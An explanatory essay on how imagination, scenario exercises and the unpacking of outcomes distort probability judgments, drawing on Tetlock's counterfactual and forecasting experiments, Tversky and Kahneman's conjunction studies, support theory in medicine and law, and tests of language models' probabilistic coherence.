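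According to the editors, the book's essays suggest that there were countless ways to prevent the rise of the West before about 1500. After that, it becomes steadily harder to find a single event that would have prevented it. By the eighteenth century a writer has to change history at several points, and after 1800 the task is almost hopeless. This roughly matches the historians in the experiment, whose average dates ran from 1731 to 1787. It is also mildly reassuring about the dangers of imagination, because the contributors spent years, including two workshops, on their alternative worlds and still found most of the late ones implausible.

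The match isn't strong confirmation, however. Two of the book's three editors ran the experiment, and they gave the contributors lengthy instructions. The choice of turning points depended partly on who was willing to write about them, and the editors say that the sample is neither random nor representative. The verdict on the period before 1500 also rests on how many possibilities there were. Unpacking is likely to mislead here, because many ways for something to fail may together be less probable than a single way for it to succeed.

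### Alternating between theory and imagination

Tetlock and Lebow recommend balancing theory against imagination, and they define good judgment as a process of "reflective equilibrium". The term comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for working back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, revising either one until they fit. A historian would do something similar with two ways of asking a question. Asking why the crisis ended peacefully brings to mind the causes of peace, such as American superiority and a shared fear of nuclear war, while asking why it did not end in war brings to mind the ways in which war could have begun. An expert who asks only one of these questions will have a lopsided view.

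She might begin with her theory and put the probability of peace at 80%. She then lists the kinds of war, estimates the probability of each, and gets a total of 58%. Together the two figures come to 138%, so she knows that something is wrong. She checks the list against her theory, asking whether Moscow would really have let a local clash spread to Berlin. She also checks the theory against the list, asking whether a rule about how governments behave applies to a frightened officer with a tactical warhead. She continues until the two figures add up to 100%.

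This is sensible advice, and the sum gives her a check that neither question supplies on its own. But it doesn't tell her how far to adjust each figure. If she trusts her first figure completely, she will cut violence to 20% and keep peace at 80%. If she trusts the list completely, peace falls to 42%. Scaling both figures down in proportion puts peace at 58%, and taking the midpoint between 80% and 42% puts it at 61%. All four answers are coherent, and her choice among them depends on whether she thinks hindsight or unpacking has distorted her judgment more. The experiments did not measure that.

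People might also use this freedom to reach the conclusion they wanted. Someone who likes definite answers can stop once he has used his theory to dismiss the listed alternatives, while someone who enjoys what-ifs can stop once those alternatives have made him doubt the theory. If people wrote down both sets of figures before trying to reconcile them, others could at least see which set they changed.

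*Unmaking the West* is close to a test of the method. The editors asked every contributor how small a change could have altered the course of history and how far the consequences could be traced with any confidence. They also asked whether the exercise had weakened or strengthened the contributor's original interpretation. In several cases, they had two scholars work on the same turning point. Victor Davis Hanson and Barry Strauss both wrote about a Persian victory over the Greeks and came to opposite conclusions. Strauss imagined a Western civilization with Persian and German foundations that eventually resembled the real one in most respects, which is a very large second-order counterfactual. Jack Goldstone and Carla Gardina Pestana also disagreed about what would have followed if England had become Catholic again.

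The editors think the essays together go some way toward reconciling the left and the right, since the left's view can hold for the centuries before 1500 and the right's for those after 1800. But this reconciliation comes from combining the essays, and it does not show that Hanson and Strauss agree. The contributors did not record probabilities at the start and end of their two years of alternating between theory and imagination, so it is impossible to say how much the process changed anyone's views.

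## Whether scenario exercises make judgments more accurate: Canada, Japan and simulated worlds

Researchers can score a forecast once its date arrives, which they cannot do for a judgment about what might have happened in 1962. Tetlock tested scenario exercises this way during the long forecasting project behind *Expert Political Judgment* and described the test in the book's seventh chapter. Businesses already paid consultants to run such exercises. The consultants ask clients to imagine more futures than they normally would, and to turn each into a full story with the forces that could bring it about. They claim that this reduces overconfidence.

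The project's main finding gave some reason to expect that scenario exercises would help. Tetlock placed his experts on a scale from fox (many ideas, loosely held) to hedgehog (one big idea), terms borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. According to Gill and colleagues, the hedgehogs forecast no better than random guessing, while the foxes showed modest foresight. Steve LeCompte adds, in a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, that this difference in style mattered more than whether experts were on the left or the right. Hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-range questions in their own specialty. They also gave more probabilities of 0% and 100%, and no reasonable scoring bonus for the bold forecasts that came true could offset the ones that failed. If hedgehogs go wrong because they consider too few possibilities, an exercise that makes them consider more should help.

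### What the exercises did to the totals

In one exercise, experts considered how Canada might break up, and in the other they considered the future of the Japanese economy. Tetlock compared specialists with "dilettantes", educated professionals judging a subject outside their own field. Participants began with a general possibility and moved to increasingly specific versions of it. According to Econlib (2006), the break-up of Canada became a story in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta explores closer ties with the United States.

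Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, higher than any of the totals for the missile crisis or the rise of the West.

LeCompte reports that imagining a future raised the probability experts gave it, and that the effect was larger for specialists than for dilettantes, for foxes than for hedgehogs, and for futures that involved a change than for those in which things stayed as they were. Foxes who specialized in the subject were the most susceptible. A specialist on Canada knows which provinces resent Ottawa and how they might support themselves financially, so she can make a story about Alberta seceding much more convincing than an outsider can. If she is also a fox, she is inclined to take the story seriously, while a hedgehog who believes that rich democracies don't break up can easily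 dismiss it. Similarly, in the unpacking experiments, experts who tolerate ambiguity had the highest totals.

LeCompte also says that the effect grew with the amount of detail. This seems to conflict with the first missile crisis experiment, in which nine supporting what-ifs made no measurable difference, but the two exercises added different kinds of detail. The what-ifs gave more support to the same three scenarios, whereas the Canadian exercise divided a break-up into separate versions, and participants could assign some probability to each.

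### What they did to accuracy

The experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, and Econlib concludes that more openness made them less accurate. LeCompte is more cautious, writing that "limited evidence" suggests a loss of accuracy, especially among foxes. That caution is justified because the exercises covered only two countries, and the forecasts for each could be checked against only one outcome.

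The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the sum of the squared gaps between each probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others). A lower score is better. The forecasts below are made up, but the probabilities in the second row add up to Tetlock's 158%.

| Forecast | Canada stays united | Only Quebec leaves | Wider break-up | Score if Canada stays united | Score if only Quebec leaves |
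|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exercise | 75% | 18% | 7% | 0.10 | 1.24 |
| After the exercise | 70% | 50% | 38% | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| After, scaled down to 100% | 44% | 32% | 24% | 0.47 | 0.71 |

Canada stayed united, so this expert would have scored much better without the exercise. It would have improved her score if Quebec had left. Quebec could easily have voted for sovereignty in the 1995 referendum. That would not have guaranteed independence by 1997, but it would have made the experts who took the break-up seriously look much wiser.

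Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* by asking how their results would change if history had gone differently. Specialists' advantage over other forecasters would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before then. A similar calculation for Canada would show how much of the apparent damage depends on the referendum.

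Some of the damage to accuracy doesn't depend on the outcome. If the expert in the table took the 58 surplus points off her three figures equally, her score would improve by 0.11 whatever happened to Canada. For any set of probabilities that adds up to more than 100%, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. She could therefore have improved on her 158% without knowing anything more about Quebec, though this doesn't mean that her original forecast was the better one.

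When Tetlock's team pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to the forecasts they had made before the exercise. Foxes tended to keep the relative weights they had arrived at during it (the bottom row of the table). Both responses restore coherence. The hedgehogs' response happened to work well because Canada held together that decade, but it also meant they learned almost nothing from the exercise, and in another decade that could have been the more serious mistake.

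### Why the past and the future need different corrections

In another set of exercises, Tetlock asked experts to recall forecasts they had made years earlier. He had kept the originals, so this time he could check the experts' answers. Experts remembered their forecasts as closer to the truth than they had been. LeCompte reports that when experts thought again about conditions at the time, both foxes and hedgehogs moved their recollections part of the way back to their actual forecasts.

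Suppose an expert gave Quebec a 30% chance of leaving Canada but, because she knows it stayed, now remembers saying 15%. Reminding her how a break-up could have happened moves her memory back toward 30%. Before the deadline, she doesn't know the outcome, so she can't make this error. Her forecast is more likely to be too high, because Tetlock's forecasters gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and specialists did this more than dilettantes. If the realistic figure was 10% and she began at 30%, an exercise that raises her forecast to 45% makes it less accurate.

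The same exercise can therefore help with one task and harm the other. Its success with memory is also limited, because an expert who correctly remembers saying 30% may still have made a bad forecast.

Forecasters may be able to keep what is useful in scenarios while keeping their probabilities consistent. The Good Judgment Project, the team that Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a later forecasting tournament, trained some volunteers in probabilistic reasoning and others in developing scenarios. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes the scenario training, which took less than an hour a year. Forecasters looked for the forces behind an outcome and considered best and worst cases, but they also learned that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. Collins calls the project's training a rare exception to the weak record of training meant to reduce bias, but that judgment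 covers both kinds of training, so it doesn't show how much the scenarios helped.

Others would use scenarios mainly to decide which questions to ask. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes efforts to combine scenario planning with numerical forecasts. In a 2019 conversation with Nathan Labenz, *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock gave the example of a scenario in which autonomous robots are widespread in war by 2025. Specialists proposed earlier events that would be more likely if that scenario were going to happen. One was an unmanned aircraft beating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight by 2020, which they thought would be twice as likely if robot warfare were coming as if it were not. If this happened, someone who had given the scenario a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, would move to odds of 2 to 9, or about 18%.

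In August 2020 an AI program beat an American F-16 pilot in a simulator, five rounds to none. Whether that counts depends on whether "by 2020" includes 2020. A tournament organizer has to settle such details, though a scenario writer can leave them vague. A weakness of the method is that researchers can score the question about the dogfight, but the outcome of one dogfight doesn't test the factor of two, which is the specialists' opinion.

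### Rerunning a simulated world

None of this provides a way to check judgments about what might have happened in the past. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, tried to create one by asking the questions about simulated worlds that researchers can run again. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains the motive. After an intelligence failure, reviewers often conclude that analysts would have avoided it by checking their assumptions or considering more hypotheses. Agencies turn these counterfactual conclusions into official practice, but there had been very little research on whether they are right.

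For the programme, Tetlock and other competitors made judgments about Civilization V, a strategy game in which players develop rival civilizations over thousands of years. Tetlock told Labenz that the game, like real history, is hard to understand because of its complexity, randomness and path dependence, meaning that early events limit what can happen later. Competitors might be asked, for example, whether the Incas and the Swedes would have gone to war if one of them had acted differently. Researchers can return to the point where that side acted, change the action and let the game continue.

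Even then, one rerun is a poor answer key. If the real chance of war after the change is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the average squared error for this yes-or-no question is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is luck, which no forecaster can reduce. If the true chance of war is 30%, a forecaster who says 30% has an average error of 0.21, and one who says 50% has an average error of 0.25. But in the 30% of reruns that end in war, the worse forecaster gets the better score. After a hundred reruns, the share that ended in war will usually be within about five points of the true chance, and researchers can compare forecasts with that share. Real history can't be rerun, which is why the Canadian result is so hard to interpret.

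IARPA says that hundreds of people made predictions in FOCUS's simulations and that the programme helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly. Its summary gives no scores to support the second claim. Tetlock called it a "leap of faith" to expect people who become good at reasoning about simulated worlds to do better in the actual one, and said that the ultimate test would be whether they did. Players also have to set aside some of what they know about the real world, because the game has its own logic and knowledge of real Swedes, for example, can mislead them.

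Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) have published figures from a similar project, *ForecastBench-Sim*, which mostly tests AI models. It uses Freeciv, a free game modeled on the Civilization series. Forecasters read a report on the state of a world at turn 60 and predict its condition at points between turns 90 and 270. For the what-if questions, the researchers copy the saved game, switch one civilization's government to a republic or add 500 gold to its treasury, and play on. Making the change themselves matters because civilizations that become republics in the ordinary course of play may already be richer or more advanced, so their later success wouldn't show what becoming a republic does.

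The researchers tested nine models, all from 2025 and since overtaken by newer ones. All nine came closer to the result in the altered world when they took the change into account than when they ignored it, though the gains were small, between 0.013 and 0.062. In a separate check with Claude Opus 4.5, adding an "if" clause that changed nothing left the squared error almost the same, at 0.165 against 0.169, but the real switch to a republic raised it to 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responded to the content of the change and not just to the wording. However, an error of 0.360 is worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% to every question. The two results are compatible if the altered worlds were much harder to predict, because taking the change into account could then improve a forecast and still leave it poor.

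People have not done well at this either. In a pilot with ten participants and 24 questions about quantities such as the number of cities, the group's combined forecasts had an average error of 0.154 (on a different scale), slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have got by spreading the probability evenly over the available answers. With so few people and only two worlds, the pilot mainly shows that the task is hard for newcomers.

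There is a little evidence on whether forecasting skill carries over from a game to the real world. Across 30 AI models, accuracy in Freeciv had a correlation of 0.43 with accuracy on real-world forecasting questions, and 0.63 for the nearest turn. But those were ordinary forecasts, not what-ifs, and generally capable models also did better in Freeciv, so models that are good at both may simply be good at most things. The correlation doesn't show whether practice in a game would improve an intelligence agency's analysts. Lee and colleagues also warn that Freeciv's computer opponents follow fixed rules, so success against them may not transfer to adversaries who adapt.

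These forecasts also leave out the hindsight that a historian judging 1962 has, because a forecaster at turn 60 doesn't know how the original game ended. To imitate the historian's position more closely, researchers could show people the whole original game before asking how one change would have altered it. They could then measure hindsight bias by comparing the answers with the reruns, and test whether listing the alternatives corrects the bias or overcorrects it.

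### Simulating real countries

The political scientist Ian Lustick proposed applying simulation to real history. In reply to Tetlock, he argued that computers can help with two obstacles to learning from history: it happens only once, and people's biases distort the lessons they draw. Tetlock had thought the idea promising in theory but impractical and unlikely to persuade anyone. Lustick disagreed, and the two later wrote *The simulation manifesto* together.

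In this method, researchers build a model of a country from theories about how its people and institutions behave, then run it many times with random variations. Lustick's replication materials for *The simulation manifesto* describe more than two decades of such projects, covering possible pasts as well as futures. The aim is to treat the actual world as one sample from a large distribution of possible worlds.

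A count of simulated histories can't be subadditive. If Quebec leaves Canada in 130 of 1,000 runs, a researcher can sort those runs by cause, date or which province follows, and the total will still be 130. A vivid story about Alberta doesn't change the count. Counting runs would have prevented the error that made the probabilities from Tetlock's experts add up to 158%.

Simulation would not have made the 13% right, because the count depends on the model's rules, which are connecting principles in another form. If the researchers wrongly assume that voters care mostly about the economy, all 1,000 runs contain the same mistake, and running the model a million times will only estimate the wrong number more precisely. A scholar who trusts balancing theory can build it into the rules, and the simulated states will then balance. The model's advantage over an argument in prose is that the assumption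 is written down, so a critic can change it and see how the count changes.

Researchers can score the model's forecasts against what actually happens. If it gives secession a 10% chance in each of fifty separate cases, about five secessions should occur. One country's history doesn't provide enough cases for that test, and a model that forecasts well could still be wrong about the effect of a change nobody has ever made. A project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, examined that weakness using simulations. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) explains that the project created four simulated societies with hidden causes to evaluate social science methods. The designers know the true causes in these societies, which no one does for Canada.

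### Predicting what the archives hold

The retrodiction tournaments that Gill and colleagues propose would use real history but score a different kind of claim, about what newly released documents show. Organizers would collect the documents and tell participants the background. Participants would record their answers, confidence and reasons before seeing the documents.

Gill and colleagues give an example of an error such a test can catch. At least one historian had concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States stopped mattering in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt grew close. Later archival work on both sides of the Atlantic showed that the debts caused friction for decades, and Britain still hasn't paid them. The original claim was an unlabeled prediction about papers the historian had not seen.

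The proposal has no tournament results yet, and nobody knows whether foxes are better than hedgehogs at predicting the past. Gill and colleagues suggest checking the work of Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian and a plausible hedgehog, against evidence that has since come to light. Hedgehogs could do better at predicting the past than they did at predicting the future, because a theory that really explains a period should help them fill the gaps in its records, though it could also lead them to infer events that never happened.

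A good score would not directly show skill at counterfactuals. A historian might correctly predict every document in a Soviet file on the missile crisis and still be wrong about how Khrushchev would have responded to an air strike, because none took place. But the files can test some of her assumptions. If she thinks he would have moved against Berlin, she can predict that his staff had plans to do so in October 1962. Finding the plans would support her view only modestly, since armies plan for many things they never do. If the relevant files are complete and contain no such plans, she should be less confident in that route to war.

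## The effect of detail on doctors, lawyers, forecasters and lay people

Very few people ever have to estimate how likely a war was in 1962, but doctors and lawyers estimate probabilities every working day, and their mistakes harm their patients and clients. Psychologists have tested both professions, along with professional forecasters and students, and found that describing a longer chain of events or dividing the possibilities more finely can raise the probability people give to an outcome. Sometimes, though, added detail lowers it.

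### Adding a cause to an outcome

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. Another group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (Both are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating.)

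Poland was under martial law at the time, and an invasion would have been an obvious reason for a break, but by the conjunction rule the longer story couldn't be more likely than the shorter one. Each forecaster judged only one version, so none contradicted themselves. People usually encounter scenarios this way, without a shorter version for comparison. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because the forecasters chose from nine answers, including 0.1% and 0.5%, and the two averages are only about one step apart.

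Students also mistakenly gave a detailed flood scenario a higher probability than a broader one that included it. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly. Their average was 3.1%, although the first question covered floods anywhere in North America from any cause.

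An added cause seems to matter most when people would not have thought of it themselves. The forecasters in Istanbul put the probability of a 30% drop in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that this gap was smaller than the one for Poland because a large drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

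They found a similar effect with motives. A group of 171 students read about Mr. P., a mild-mannered businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked what a police investigation might conclude about him. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it more likely than his being a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% did. A prosecutor who adds a guess about motive can therefore make a case more convincing, even though the added detail makes it less probable.

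Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people judge a story by averaging the probabilities of its events, so that adding any likely event could raise the story's probability. They asked students whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. When the man with the heart attack and the man over 55 were two unrelated people, the error rate fell to 29%. Averaging would have produced as many errors in both versions, because the separate probabilities were the same. The link between age and heart attacks apparently caused about half of the errors.

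### Adding a detail that fits

Added detail can mislead people even when it doesn't supply a cause, as in Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Feminism doesn't explain why anyone would work in a bank, but it makes the description sound more like Linda. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost nobody made this mistake.

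Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 specialists in internal medicine short case descriptions, such as a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, and asked them to rank symptoms by how likely the patient was to have them. Shortness of breath is typical of such a clot, while partial paralysis is very unusual. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom as more likely than the unusual symptom alone, although a combination can't be more likely than either of its parts.

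When the researchers asked 62 of the doctors how they had understood the question, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one among possibly several. This suggests that few had read "partial paralysis" as paralysis without shortness of breath, which would have made their ranking reasonable. In a separate session, 24 doctors discussed their answers to the questionnaire. They didn't defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

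Offering money did not reduce the error much either. In a problem about rolling a die, some students could win $25 if the sequence they picked came up. About 65% of them picked a sequence that could not be the more probable one, as did 62% of students with no money at stake.

Changing the question helped a lot more. Tversky and Kahneman asked different groups of students about heart attacks in a health survey, and varied how they asked:

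| What the students estimated | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| Percentage with a heart attack, and percentage over 55 with one | 65% |
| The same, after also estimating the percentage over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after also estimating the number over 55 | 11% |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that this fallacy and several other biases disappear when problems are expressed as frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathizes with Gigerenzer's way of thinking, but much less with his wish to discredit the earlier findings. That seems about right. An error rate of 11% is a great improvement on 65%, and it suggests that people understand the rule when they can picture the men as a crowd with a smaller crowd inside it. But there was only one 1983, so a forecaster who imagines a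 hundred of them in order to count Soviet invasions has to invent the frequencies.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. They warned against using them as the main way to estimate a probability, partly because of the conjunction fallacy. Another reason was that scenarios make an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a plan with seven steps, each 90% likely to succeed, has a 48% chance of working (0.9⁷). Its success sounds believable because each step is likely. Failure is slightly more likely overall, but it could happen at any of the seven steps, and failure at any particular step sounds unlikely.

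### Dividing outcomes in the clinic and the courtroom

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* describes an experiment in which splitting broad causes of death into more specific ones raised their total judged probability. One group of students judged how likely it was that a randomly chosen American had died of natural causes, and averaged 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and gave them 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The figure for unnatural causes also rose, from 32% as a single category to 53% as the sum of accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes.

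Over 90% of American deaths have natural causes, so unpacking natural deaths made the students' estimates more accurate, while unpacking unnatural deaths made them much less accurate. The totals rose in both cases, so a higher total is not evidence that unpacking corrected an underestimate.

Doctors also judged a set of diagnoses more probable when some of them were named separately. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. They gave these three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these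 covered the same diagnoses as "none of the above" on the short list. Gastroenteritis received 31% from the doctors with the short list and 16% from those with the long one.

Appendicitis is a textbook cause of pain in that place, so the longer list may have reminded some doctors of an illness they should have considered. A lapse of memory can't explain the researchers' next result, however. They told 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack, and each doctor judged one of four possible outcomes:

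| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| He dies in hospital | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |

The doctors' probabilities total 164%. Doctors already know that a patient might live for between one and ten years. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that the doctors focused on the named outcome and gave too little weight to the unnamed ones.

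Doctors might also overestimate any outcome they are asked about, perhaps because they take the question as a hint. If so, their estimates for just two outcomes should also total more than 100%. The researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students. Those who judged the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay averaged 78%, and those who judged the chance that he would die there averaged 21%. The total of 99% is close to the 100% that support theory predicts. But the missile crisis experts' first answers for peace and war totaled 119%, perhaps because the alternative to a peaceful settlement is less obvious than the alternative to dying.

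A longer list of possible diagnoses can also affect what doctors do. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache who had been taking steroids for years. Half read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", and 20% of them recommended a brain scan. The other half read a list that added four more serious conditions, and 32% recommended one. This result is weaker than the others because, with about 74 students in each half, a gap of 12 points is roughly 1.7 standard errors. That passes the usual 5% test only if the test is one-sided, counting only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. The longer list may also have helped some students, since long-term steroid use makes a dangerous infection more likely.

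Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking as a remedy. A doctor who has settled on one diagnosis should list the alternatives and compare them at the same level of detail, because she is likely to underestimate those she leaves vague. Listing them will tend to lower the probability she gives her favored diagnosis, which is an improvement only if that probability was too high.

Lawyers behave much like doctors. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) reports six studies with experienced attorneys on injury claims, custody disputes and antitrust cases. Three tested whether the attorneys' probabilities add up to 100% for two complementary outcomes and to more than 100% for three or more outcomes. Two others compared a general description of an outcome with a list of the ways it could happen. The lawyers' answers were consistent with support theory.

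In the sixth study, which dealt with advice about settling, a list of ways the client might win made lawyers more inclined to turn an offer down, and a list of ways the client might lose made them more inclined to accept. This effect could cost a client money. Suppose, for example, that a claim is worth $100,000 if it succeeds, and ignore the costs of a trial. A lawyer who puts the chance of winning at 50% should advise her client to accept an offer of $55,000. If she lists the ways they could win and her estimate rises to 60%, she should advise the client to refuse it. The lawyer on the other side may also make a list and put his own chance of winning at 60%. He would then value the claim at $40,000, and no settlement would satisfy both sides unless each would pay a good deal to avoid a trial.

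### The lean towards equal shares

These results have another possible explanation, in which nobody finds any story persuasive. Craig Fox, who ran the studies of lawyers, and Robert Clemen proposed it in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They think that people who face a set of categories start by giving each one an equal share, then adjust these shares for what they know, but not by enough. A simple version is

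judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

where n is the number of categories, "belief" is the probability that the person's knowledge supports, and w is the strength of the pull towards equal shares, from 0 to 1. Splitting a category in two raises its total because it now receives two equal shares instead of one.

The Stanford doctors responded to which diseases were on the list as well as to how many. Their estimates for gastroenteritis were close to an equal share of the total, at 31% with three categories (an equal share is 33%) and 16% with six (an equal share is 17%). If only the number of categories had mattered, ectopic pregnancy, which was on both lists, should have fallen by the same amount. But since the doctors' answers had to add up to 100%, it must have received about 19% on the short list and 15% on the long one, a drop of only 4 points against 15 for gastroenteritis.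 Perhaps gastroenteritis lost so much because appendicitis, which was only on the long list, explains the same pain better.

In the heart attack case, a pull towards equal shares can account for at most 28 of the 64 percentage points by which the doctors' total exceeded 100%, if the pull was the same for every outcome. A doctor who judges one outcome against everything else faces two categories, so the pull is towards 50%. If w is the weight given to that 50%, the judgments of two outcomes will still add up to 100%, because the pull raises one by as much as it lowers the other, but the judgments of four will add up to (1 + w) × 100%. A total of 164% would therefore need a w of 0.64. No outcome could then receive less than 32%, even from doctors who thought it impossible, but these doctors gave death in hospital only 14%, which requires a w of 0.28 or less.

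Support theory and the lean towards equal shares make different predictions about plain categories such as numerical ranges. If detail raises probability estimates by making possibilities vivid or reminding people of forgotten ones, then splitting a range of numbers into smaller ranges should have little effect. But Fox and Clemen found that people lean towards equal shares with numerical ranges too. They also found the lean among leading experts in decision analysis, though it was weaker in people who knew more about the subject.

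That last finding helps interpret Tetlock's exercise on the future of Canada, which inflated specialists' probabilities more than dilettantes'. If equal shares were the main cause, the specialists should have been affected less. In the missile crisis experiments, however, dividing probability equally would have given six kinds of violence six shares whether or not anyone found them believable, so some of the rise in those totals may not have come from imagination.

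### When examples lower the probability

Support theory holds that naming parts of a class can raise its support but never lower it. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai) describes experiments from 2004 in which Steven Sloman and colleagues found exceptions. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", although the two phrases cover the same deaths.

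Sloman's explanation is that people think of only a few members of a large class. The word "disease" makes them think of typical killers such as cancer and heart disease. When a description names cirrhosis, they think about cirrhosis instead, which seems a less likely way to die. Support theory assumes that they think about both. When the named examples are untypical and improbable, support theory therefore predicts no change or a rise in the judged probability, while Sloman predicts a fall. If the examples are typical, Sloman expects little change, because people would have thought of them anyway. If they are untypical but probable, he expects a rise. His experiments supported all three of his predictions, and later studies found the same pattern when people estimated how long a task would take or how much they would spend.

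Sloman's result contradicts only one claim of support theory, that a list has at least as much support as the general description. It doesn't affect the claim that parts judged one at a time add up to more than the whole. The historians and the doctors in Tel Aviv gave each outcome a separate probability, so their inflated totals are not in doubt. But the result suggests that a longer description doesn't always seem more probable. Someone who tries to convince others that a war is likely by describing three very odd ways it could start may leave them thinking it less likely than if he had given no examples.

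The choice of examples can also matter when they are equally typical and equally probable. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked some people, for instance, how likely a randomly chosen Italian businessman was to travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". Others answered the same question with Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki as the examples. The researchers had matched the cities in pilot studies, so the main difference was whether they came from one part of Europe or several. Across four experiments with 1,115 participants, people gave higher probabilities overall when the examples were varied than when they were similar.

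In the first of these experiments, with 86 Italians, a third group judged descriptions without any examples. Compared with this group's judgments, varied examples raised the average probability somewhat and similar examples lowered it somewhat, although with groups of about 30 neither comparison is precise.

Both lists had three cities and a remainder, so equal shares can't explain why one did better. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that Warsaw already brings Budapest and Prague to mind, while Helsinki may bring Stockholm to mind and so lead people to consider another part of Europe. Someone who sees three Eastern European capitals might also misread the question as being about Eastern Europe, in which case a lower answer would be correct. To make this less likely, the researchers spelled out the alternative, which was not traveling to any European city.

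### Imagining the same alternative again

In all these studies, people considered each possibility once. Felipe De Brigard, Karl Szpunar and Daniel Schacter tested the effect of repetition in *Coming to Grips With the Past* (2013). Participants recalled good, bad and neutral experiences from their own lives. A week later they made up other ways those experiences could have gone, some better and some worse than what had happened. The next day they imagined each alternative again, either once or four times. The alternatives they had imagined four times became easier to picture and more detailed, but seemed less plausible.

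This result is difficult to explain if people judge probability only by how easily something comes to mind, because the alternatives should then have become more plausible. In *Get Real*, a related study from the same year, Szpunar and Schacter found that repetition made imagined future events seem more plausible when the events were emotional, but not when they were neutral.

One possible reason for the difference is that people remember what actually happened in the past, but have no such memory of the future. Someone who imagines having caught a train also remembers standing on the platform as it left, and imagining the catch again may strengthen that memory too. If this is right, alternatives to events that people barely remember should lose less plausibility with repetition than alternatives to events they remember well.

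De Brigard's result doesn't overturn the findings on the missile crisis, because the studies differed. De Brigard's participants repeated a single alternative and rated its plausibility, while the experts on the crisis judged several alternatives and gave probabilities. The experts also had no personal memory of the crisis being settled in Kennedy's office. Still, De Brigard's result makes it risky to assume that a historian who spends years on one alternative will come to believe in it. For scenarios about the future, the evidence suggests that repetition does make people believe them more, particularly when the scenarios are frightening.

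### Language models

Researchers have also given some of these problems to language models. *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3* (2023), by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave the usual wrong answer to the Linda problem. This is weak evidence about how the model handles probability, because it could have learned that answer from the many textbooks and web pages that discuss the problem.

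In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked models for the probabilities of related events rather than relying on one famous problem. They then checked whether the answers fitted together as probability theory requires. The answers often didn't, and the deviations resembled people's.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Daniel Paleka and colleagues used such checks to test forecasters. If a model gives both main American parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, a trader could make a guaranteed profit by betting against both at those odds. They measured incoherence by the size of this profit, and found that more coherent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. Researchers can therefore learn something about a forecaster's quality before any of the events happen, though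 a coherent forecast can still be badly wrong.

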